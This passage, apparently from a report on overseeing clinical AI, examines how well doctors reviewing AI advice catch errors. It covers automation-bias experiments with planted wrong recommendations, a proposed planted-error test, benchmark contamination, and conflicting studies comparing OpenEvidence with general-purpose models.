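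This work is easy to underestimate. In the same study, Ahmed and colleagues expected neurologists to rate twelve answers and look at any references in 30 to 45 minutes. That is about three minutes per answer, enough to check only one ambiguous reference.

A hospital that can't check everything has to choose what to leave out. Suppose it has 100 answers with 2,800 claims, of which 280 (10%) are unsupported. In each answer, five claims could change the treatment, and these are unsupported at the same rate, so there are 50 unsupported treatment claims in total. The table compares four policies, using the same two to five minutes per claim:

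| Policy | Claims read | Hours | Unsupported claims left | Of these, treatment claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,800 | 93–233 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-based sampling: all treatment claims and a random 10% of the rest | 730 | 24–61 | 207 | 0 |
| Flagged claims only | 504 | 17–42 | 28 | 5 |
| Flagged claims and all treatment claims | 914 | 30–76 | 23 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that a verifier catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, as in the earlier triage example. All four rows assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes, which is too generous.

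Risk-based sampling leaves the largest number of unsupported claims in place, but it also measures how common they are. If 23 of the 230 randomly chosen claims are unsupported, the hospital can estimate that about 7% to 15% of the other claims are too. That estimate helps the hospital decide whether to keep using the system, but it doesn't help a patient whose answer contains an error outside the sample. The reviewers also have to read the cited passages, not just confirm that the papers exist, because a wrong reference usually leads to a real paper.

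Reviewing only flagged claims takes the least time, but the reviewer can't reject a claim that the verifier doesn't flag. The combined policy is the best choice in this example because it takes less than a third as much time as full review and still sends every treatment claim to an expert.

### A sample review record

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations often use an org chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, specifying what the reviewer may decide, what should trigger an intervention and where to escalate a problem, and recording what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

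Some of this belongs in a standing policy, and the rest in a record of each decision. For the 60-year-old with a liver score of 2.37, a record of an override could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and authority | Dr A. Example, general practitioner; may accept, change or reject the advice |
| Model | Product name, model version and date of the document index |
| Source version | American Gastroenterological Association pathway, March 2026 revision |
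| Inputs | Age 60, AST 50, ALT 40, platelets 200 × 10⁹ per litre, with the sample date |
| AI recommendation | FIB-4 is 2.37; arrange a second liver test |
| Passages shown | The sentence that sets the threshold of 1.3; opened by the reviewer |
| Time | Four minutes from opening the answer to the decision |
| Decision | Changed: repeat the blood test in a month, then decide |
| Reason for override | The patient had pneumonia when the sample was taken, and acute illness distorts the score |
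| Outcome | Repeat AST 20, ALT 25, FIB-4 1.2; no second liver test needed now |

The system's calculation was correct and the guideline passage supported its advice, but it had no record of the recent illness that changed the decision. If several doctors record the same reason for an override, the developer knows to add a question about recent illness. The outcome shows whether the override was right, so the hospital can learn from both good and bad overrides.

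The hospital should record accepted advice in the same way, with a short reason. Otherwise it can't distinguish a doctor who read the passage and agreed from one who clicked without looking. Even a doctor who opened the passage may not have read it.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these might not include the doctor's reasons. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law calls for it. Patients can bring malpractice claims years after treatment, so a hospital should normally keep the review record for as long as the medical record.

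### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

A hospital that can't check its AI system's answers may still want a doctor's name on each one. If an answer harms a patient, the doctor can take the blame even with no realistic chance of having found the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

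More accurate systems may make human review less reliable. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accuracy creates trust and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct answers in a row may read the next one less carefully, even though the hospital still relies on the review.

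The law can place duties on organisations as well as reviewers, as Articles 14 and 26 do for the provider and the deployer. A hospital that gave a doctor thirty seconds to review each answer would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support, and the times in the review record would be evidence against it. But the articles do not settle who compensates an injured patient, and the professional rules still hold the doctor responsible.

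Engineering handles this better, because the engineer responsible for a design can also veto it. Where the law requires a sealed design, the client can't build until an engineer agrees to seal it, so an engineer who needs another day to check the load has some power to insist on it. A doctor whose employer expects forty approvals an hour is responsible for them but doesn't have that power.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its proposed form of human oversight works. Hospitals and engineering firms could apply the same rule by planting errors in a trial run and counting how many their reviewers catch in the time they normally have. If the reviewers miss too many, the organisation should give them more time or better evidence or, if it can't, stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

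## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

A reviewer with enough time, evidence and authority can still miss a wrong recommendation because of automation bias. Reviewers may follow bad advice, for example by starting a drug that the AI system wrongly suggested. They may also overlook something they would have noticed on their own, because the system did not mention it.

### Evidence for both forms

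*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two experiments on breast X-rays. In one, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

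The other experiment concerned cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without the system. On the cases it missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Both test sets contained far more AI errors than radiologists would see in practice, so the effect in a clinic could be smaller. The problem is also not specific to AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

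### When following the tool is reasonable

Relying on a tool that is usually right is not in itself automation bias. Sánchez also covers a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and those with AI had 44% fewer scans to read. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. A radiologist who refused to rely on that system would probably have found fewer cancers.

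To separate reasonable reliance from bias, testers have to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this with 623 members of the public who judged whether skin photographs showed melanoma. Advice with a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases, so the average gain was:

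(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points

If those two effects stayed the same, the advice would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 61% of the time. People therefore did better overall with the advice, although they did worse when the AI was wrong than they would have done alone. A hospital that relies on reviewers as a safeguard needs to know both figures, the 7.7 and the 21.1.

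### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

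Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

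No group worked without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from help that the second group did not receive, rather than harm from the errors. The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to remove the problem. Sánchez points out that everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't tell us whether training reduces the problem.

Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the scores given by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95%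 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error, and these models may detect an error that a researcher planted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

### NOHARM and the good advice that physicians left out

Reviewers can also go wrong by rejecting or ignoring good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests medical advice on 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by whether the benefit to the patient outweighed the harm. Advice loses points for including a harmful action or omitting an appropriate one, and a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild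 one.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication. GPT-5.5 gave better advice, to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist.

Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the AI system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions. Evidence tracing can miss these, because a reviewer can trace every claim in an answer to a sound source and still not notice a missing test. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to work out independently what a complete answer should contain.

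In April 2026, Wu and colleagues used the same cases in a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: ordinary resources without AI, a chat with GPT-5.4, and any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. A program graded the resulting 606 plans in the same way as the AI systems' answers.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. In the 222 cases where physicians used the GPT-5.4 chat, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages and often left appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved separately, because each contributed something the other missed.

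Part of the physicians' shortfall may come from the grading. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the program often counted an action as omitted if the plan only implied it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A busy doctor may not write these down. The researchers did not plant errors, so the study shows how physicians use a strong model but not how many wrong suggestions they would reject.

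AI helped physicians less in an earlier trial than in NOHARM, although the tasks were different. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In both studies, people with access to a strong model did worse than the model alone.

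### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

Explanations could help reviewers reject bad advice by exposing faulty reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested image explanations in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment. The Hospitalist reports that they randomised 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations (226) or without them (231). The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

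Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

Later studies of image explanations have found small gains at best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when explanations accompanied the predictions, but 20 of them did worse.

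Written explanations have produced mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
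|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. But that format also made GPT-4 more accurate, and radiologists who saw a single diagnosis followed wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. When the team compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from only four to seven cases per format. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning did not make up for biased output.

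### Experience and the order of decisions

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so the physicians must often have given a different first answer when its advice was correct. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' expertise.

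That conclusion is only partly convincing, because people who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. Better support comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

The researchers also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. The order didn't significantly affect the physicians' final accuracy. But it did affect the share of physicians the study calls "deferential", meaning they were right only in cases where the AI was right. That share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer and written explanation came first. Each physician saw only two or three wrong AI answers, so one who got those cases wrong independently would also count as deferential.

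In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu says that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Asking reviewers to commit to a view before they see the recommendation takes little effort and could plausibly help, but the study does not show that it makes their final decisions more accurate, so an organisation has good reason to test it on its own staff.

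### Do citations help, or only raise trust?

Reviewers can use citations to check an answer only if they open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some saw citations from a web search on the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

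People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half of those who saw citations never checked any. These figures may overstate how much they read, because the website displayed a source's address when someone moved the mouse over its number.

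People who checked the sources reported less trust. Reading the sources may have made them doubtful, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or fabricated. People who trusted the results more spent less time evaluating them.

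Neither experiment tested professionals in their own field or counted how many errors people caught. Citations could still help a clinician who knows what to look for, particularly if a link leads to the exact passage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Easier checking should therefore reduce automation bias, but to confirm this, a hospital would need to compare how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch with and without citations.

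### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to still be able to do the work themselves. Sánchez describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

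The study was not randomised. Sánchez notes that a change in the patients, the season or an existing trend could explain the fall, and that three months is too short to show lasting harm. The result is still a reason to monitor how well clinicians perform without AI. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients probably benefit while the system is running. Any loss of skill would matter when the system is unavailable or misses a growth.

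There is much less evidence from engineering and science. EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals, who were concerned that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks, but the survey did not measure their performance. Comparable experiments on engineers or scientists reviewing AI work are hard to find. The structural design study described earlier, for example, used a script in place of a human user. An engineering firm therefore has even more reason than a hospital to run its own test.

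### A planted-error test

An organisation can run this test on past cases, where a missed error can't harm anyone:

1. Assemble 200 cases with AI recommendations, 180 right and 20 wrong, and have independent experts confirm which are which. Use the tool's own past mistakes where possible, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Include omissions, such as a missing follow-up test, as well as bad advice, such as a beam sized for the wrong floor load.
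2. Split the cases into two sets with ten errors each, and the reviewers into two groups. One group sees the AI's advice immediately for set A but writes down its own answer first for set B. The other group does the reverse.
3. Give reviewers their normal time and sources. Tell them that some recommendations are wrong, but not how many, and log which sources they open.
4. Have graders mark the final answers without knowing which group or condition they came from.

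The answers reviewers commit to before seeing the advice also show how well they work alone. If they try less hard because they know help is coming, a separate group without AI would give a fairer comparison.

Suppose one reviewer reads each case under each condition, with these invented results:

| | Correct when the AI was right (180 cases) | Correct when the AI was wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
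|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 153 | 14 | 167 (83.5%) |
| AI alone | 180 | 0 | 180 (90%) |
| Together, AI's advice first | 176 | 9 | 185 (92.5%) |
| Together, reviewer commits first | 174 | 13 | 187 (93.5%) |

Reviewers and AI do better together than either does alone. But in the 20 cases where the AI's advice was wrong, reviewers who saw the advice first got only 9 right, compared with 14 when working alone. This difference of five cases is the automation bias. Reviewers who committed to an answer before seeing the advice got 13 right.

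The totals depend on the 10% error rate that the testers chose. If the tool is really wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers keep a share k of its right answers and correct a share c of its wrong ones, then:

Accuracy = (1 − e) × k + e × c

Suppose a random sample of the tool's ordinary output shows that it is wrong in only 2% of cases. In 1,000 cases, reviewers who see its advice first would correct 9 of the 20 wrong answers but change about 22 of the 980 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy would be about 96.7%, compared with 98% for the tool alone. Review might still be worthwhile if the errors that reviewers correct are more dangerous than those they introduce, so the organisation should record the harm each error could cause.

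### How uncertain the catch rate is

Twenty errors are too few to give a precise catch rate. If reviewers correct 13 of them, the estimate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. For a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases, that range means 0.4% to 1.1% of its outputs would still be wrong after review, not counting any errors the reviewers add. Even if reviewers corrected all 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 84%.

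| Wrong recommendations in the test | Corrected | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 43–82% |
| 100 | 65 | 55–74% |
| 400 | 260 | 60–70% |

The test also can't establish that committing first is better. The interval for 9 out of 20 is 26% to 66%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 13 out of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 45% and 65%, the organisation would need about 95 wrong recommendations in each condition.

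Asking ten reviewers to read the same 20 errors produces 200 decisions, which helps show how reviewers differ. Those decisions are much weaker evidence of whether reviewers would catch other errors the tool might make, because those 20 could be unusually easy or hard to spot. Writing new errors is better, and a hospital that tests ten new ones a month would have tested 100 after ten months.

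## Finding failures that benchmark scores hide

An organisation usually sees a tool's benchmark scores before it can test the tool with its own reviewers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and a model can score well for reasons that do not apply to real work. The questions may have been in its training data, or it may rely on cues unrelated to the skill being tested. The benchmark may also omit steps that real work requires, or its score may average easy cases with hard ones.

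Some benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, four models scored within six questions of each other. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin, a model from OpenEvidence, answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

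### Memorised questions

Data contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions, can raise its score considerably. Suppose 40% of a test's questions were in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the new ones. Its score is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, 12 points higher than its accuracy on new questions.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the correct option in familiar multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". This removes the familiar answer a model might recognise, but a model that works out the answer should still reject the other options and choose the new one. All six models did worse on the 68 altered questions than on the originals, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3.

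Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. It can be harder, for people as well as models, to reject every other option than to spot one good answer, so a tester should also give the altered questions to clinicians. Newer models have replaced all six, and their developers or customers can easily repeat the test because it needs no new medical content.

### Cues that replace the skill

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six leading models on six benchmarks that combine text with medical images. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image. Trivial changes to the prompt also altered the models' answers, and the models gave convincing but flawed reasoning. Newer models scored higher but were not consistently more robust.

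A model that answers correctly without the image is not always at fault. If the text describes an elderly smoker who is coughing up blood, a doctor would suspect lung cancer before looking at the scan. But a question like that does not test whether the model can read scans. If a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them, only the 20-point difference is evidence that it used the images. A hospital buying a tool to read scans should give that difference more weight than the 80% score.

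Removing the image also doesn't show whether the model uses it when it is there. A tester can find out by substituting an image that fits a different option. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably relying on something else. This is the same method as changing the liver threshold in a retrieved guideline to see whether the advice changes.

### Steps that the test leaves out

Exam questions usually state the problem and supply the relevant facts. A doctor has to decide which examinations and tests to do, so a benchmark that supplies the results leaves out much of the work. ScienceAlert describes a study of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open*. The models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time when given only basic details, such as age, sex and symptoms. Their accuracy rose above 90% when they were given examination findings and laboratory results.

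In the *BMJ Open* audit of five chatbots described earlier, experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions. Patients and doctors ask many open-ended questions, so a test of only closed questions would probably give too favourable a result.

Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports a similar gap on BRIDGE, a benchmark that uses health records, case reports and consultations with patients. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. A hospital therefore can't infer a model's BRIDGE score from its exam score. The tasks and scoring differ, so the gap does not measure how much ability a model loses in practice.

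### Med Evidence Bench

Zhao and colleagues built Med Evidence Bench, whose links between claims and sources were described earlier, to test knowledge and its use separately. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
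| Standardised scenarios | 852 | A clinical question with only the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory cases | 365 | A complete laboratory report, limited background and no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

The scores are Evidence Trace Scores. Physicians gave each expected part of an answer a number of points according to its clinical importance, and the score is:

Evidence Trace Score = points earned on items without a serious safety error / all available points

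One serious safety error removes all the points for that case. Suppose a model answers two cases worth 10 points each. It earns 6 points on the first and would have earned 8 on the second, but it misuses a critical threshold in the second, so that case scores 0. Its total is 6/20, or 0.30, rather than 14/20.

Ahmed and colleagues' Evidence Traceability Score, from the Provenance Gap study, has almost the same name and the same abbreviation, ETS, but it measures the share of an answer's claims that carry a verifiable PubMed number (PMID). An answer that attached a real PMID to every claim could score 1 even if all the claims were wrong. On Med Evidence Bench, a correct answer can earn many points without naming a source, because only one group of criteria requires one, and that group makes up about a third of the expected elements in the real cases.

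Zhao and colleagues divided the real cases into six stages. The liver example illustrates each one:

| Stage | In the liver example | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant findings | Pick out the liver enzymes and platelet count | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculate | Work out that FIB-4 is 2.37 | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Match evidence | State the threshold of 1.3 and name the guideline | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
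| Apply evidence | Judge that the guideline covers this patient and that the score is above the threshold | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommend | Advise a second liver test | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
| Avoid listed serious errors | Do not change a laboratory value | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

The calculation score is a good example of what exams don't measure. Any of these systems could probably calculate FIB-4 if asked, but in a real case they first had to recognise that the report contained the inputs and that the result would matter.

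### How to read the low scores

Every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it. The prompts did not ask for sources, so the 0.165 partly measures whether a system provides them unprompted.

The same problem may affect the recommendation stage, which had the lowest score even though it did not require a source. A system asked to interpret a report might not suggest what to do next. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for the rule, its source and the next step would help show which of these the systems cannot provide and which they merely left out.

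Longer answers also scored higher, since they have more chances to include an expected element. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, the score rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length did not change the models' ranking on the real cases, although the adjustment applied the length effect measured in two models to all ten.

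A language model graded the answers. On 1,296 judgements, it agreed with the majority of three physicians 94.5% of the time, about as often as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues. However, the physicians checked answers from only one model, and only for the real cases.

The materials were in Chinese, so the scores may partly reflect how familiar each system was with Chinese medical terms and practice. The team submitted each item once, using OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other systems through programming interfaces. No physicians took the test, so a hospital can't tell from the best system's score of 0.447 whether that system did better or worse than the hospital's own doctors would have.

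### Averages over unlike cases

Baichuan-M4, a medical model, had the highest overall score, 0.563. It was the best system at matching evidence but the worst at recommending what to do next. OpenEvidence rose from seventh on the standardised scenarios to first on the real cases, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. Choosing a tool by its overall score could easily lead to the wrong one for the hospital's needs.

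Scores also varied by subject. For acute pancreatitis, all ten systems scored between 0.667 and 0.861, while the average for autoimmune diseases was 0.023. The autoimmune figure is imprecise because there were only six cases, but the overall score does not show the difference between subjects. Averages can also hide poor results in small groups of patients.

An average score also depends on the mix of cases. If a tool is right in 98% of simple lookups and 50% of complex cases, it scores 93.2% on a test with 900 lookups and 100 complex cases. In a clinic where half the questions are complex, the same tool would be right only 74% of the time.

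### When people use the chatbot

Benchmarks also leave out the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Some used one of three chatbots, and a comparison group used whatever they normally would at home. ScienceAlert reports that the chatbots alone reached the right answer almost 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the comparison group.

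In the transcripts, participants often left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. But they usually suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and many participants did not include the right one in their final answer. About half or more of the drop from 95% to 35% therefore happened after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

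Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also had language models play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people and were a poor guide to how real people would do. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that replaces the user with a script, including the structural design study described earlier. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study are now old. Newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but a developer can find out only by testing them with people.

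Doctors know better which facts to report, but they also lose information. In the NOHARM study, doctors left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

### Do general models beat specialist clinical tools?

Two studies published in June 2026 gave opposite answers to this question. One, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in final form in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. The other is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

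| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench and 100 from physicians at NYU Langone Health | 620 from OpenEvidence users and 187 from HealthBench |
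| Physician graders | 12, for the NYU questions | 149, matched to the questions by specialty |
| Grading by physicians | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Best results | General models | OpenEvidence |

HealthBench is a set of health conversations released by OpenAI. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objects that the general models had seen the public benchmarks' answers in training and that an AI company's benchmark can favour its own models. A medical officer at UpToDate's owner adds that language models grade the HealthBench answers and tend to reward those that resemble their own.

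The contamination objection is reasonable, and the journal's reviewers had already raised it. One reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the first version had fundamental flaws, though its core observation might be correct. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the team added the 100 NYU questions in response. Those questions were not public, so the models could not have memorised them, and the general models still did better. OpenEvidence objected that the team had not explained how it chose the questions. Outsiders can't check the selection because the team released only a sample.

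OpenEvidence also called for the paper's retraction. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. A conflict of interest is a reason for others to repeat the study, but it does not show that the results are wrong. The physicians who graded the answers to the NYU questions also did not know which system had written each one. OpenEvidence's objection to MedQA seems inconsistent with its later publicity for Darwin's perfect score on it, although the company did warn that such benchmarks test models without a human user.

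Exame (2026) reports that *Nature Medicine* published correspondence in September questioning how far the conclusions of an AI comparison could go, given the limits of its tests. The correspondence's title, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison* (Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati, 2026), is a fair summary. The comparison supports conclusions about three sets of questions and particular versions of the tools, but not about care in general.

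### The opposing study

Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare pairs of answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. They scored each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 had −21.1. OpenEvidence had a clear lead, but many comparisons were ties, and physicians judged it more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 in only 38.1% of direct comparisons.

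TechTarget reported that OpenEvidence had not disclosed its role, but the preprint's conflict-of-interest statement discloses that the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The researchers also released the questions, answers and ratings so others can check the work.

The choice of physicians is a weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Those with OpenEvidence accounts favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points, and the others favoured it by 22.6. Since it led in both groups, familiarity probably does not explain the whole result. The questions also came from people who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence and who may have sent it the kinds of questions it answers well.

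A more basic problem is that nobody traced the claims to their evidence, though the ratings are still useful as specialists' impressions of the answers. The median physician took 127 seconds to compare two answers on all five points, which is barely enough time to check one ambiguous reference by Ahmed and colleagues' estimate. In the main analysis, physicians also rated the quality of the sources without seeing the citations, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on that question.

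### Why the results differ

The type of question probably matters. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to ask short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were much longer. But OpenEvidence also came first when Feng's physicians compared answers to questions from HealthBench, the benchmark on which it had lost in the other study. The method of grading or changes to the tools must therefore also account for some of the difference between the studies' results.

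Answer length may also have contributed. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 in those cases but +2.1 when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence still led when its own answers were shorter.

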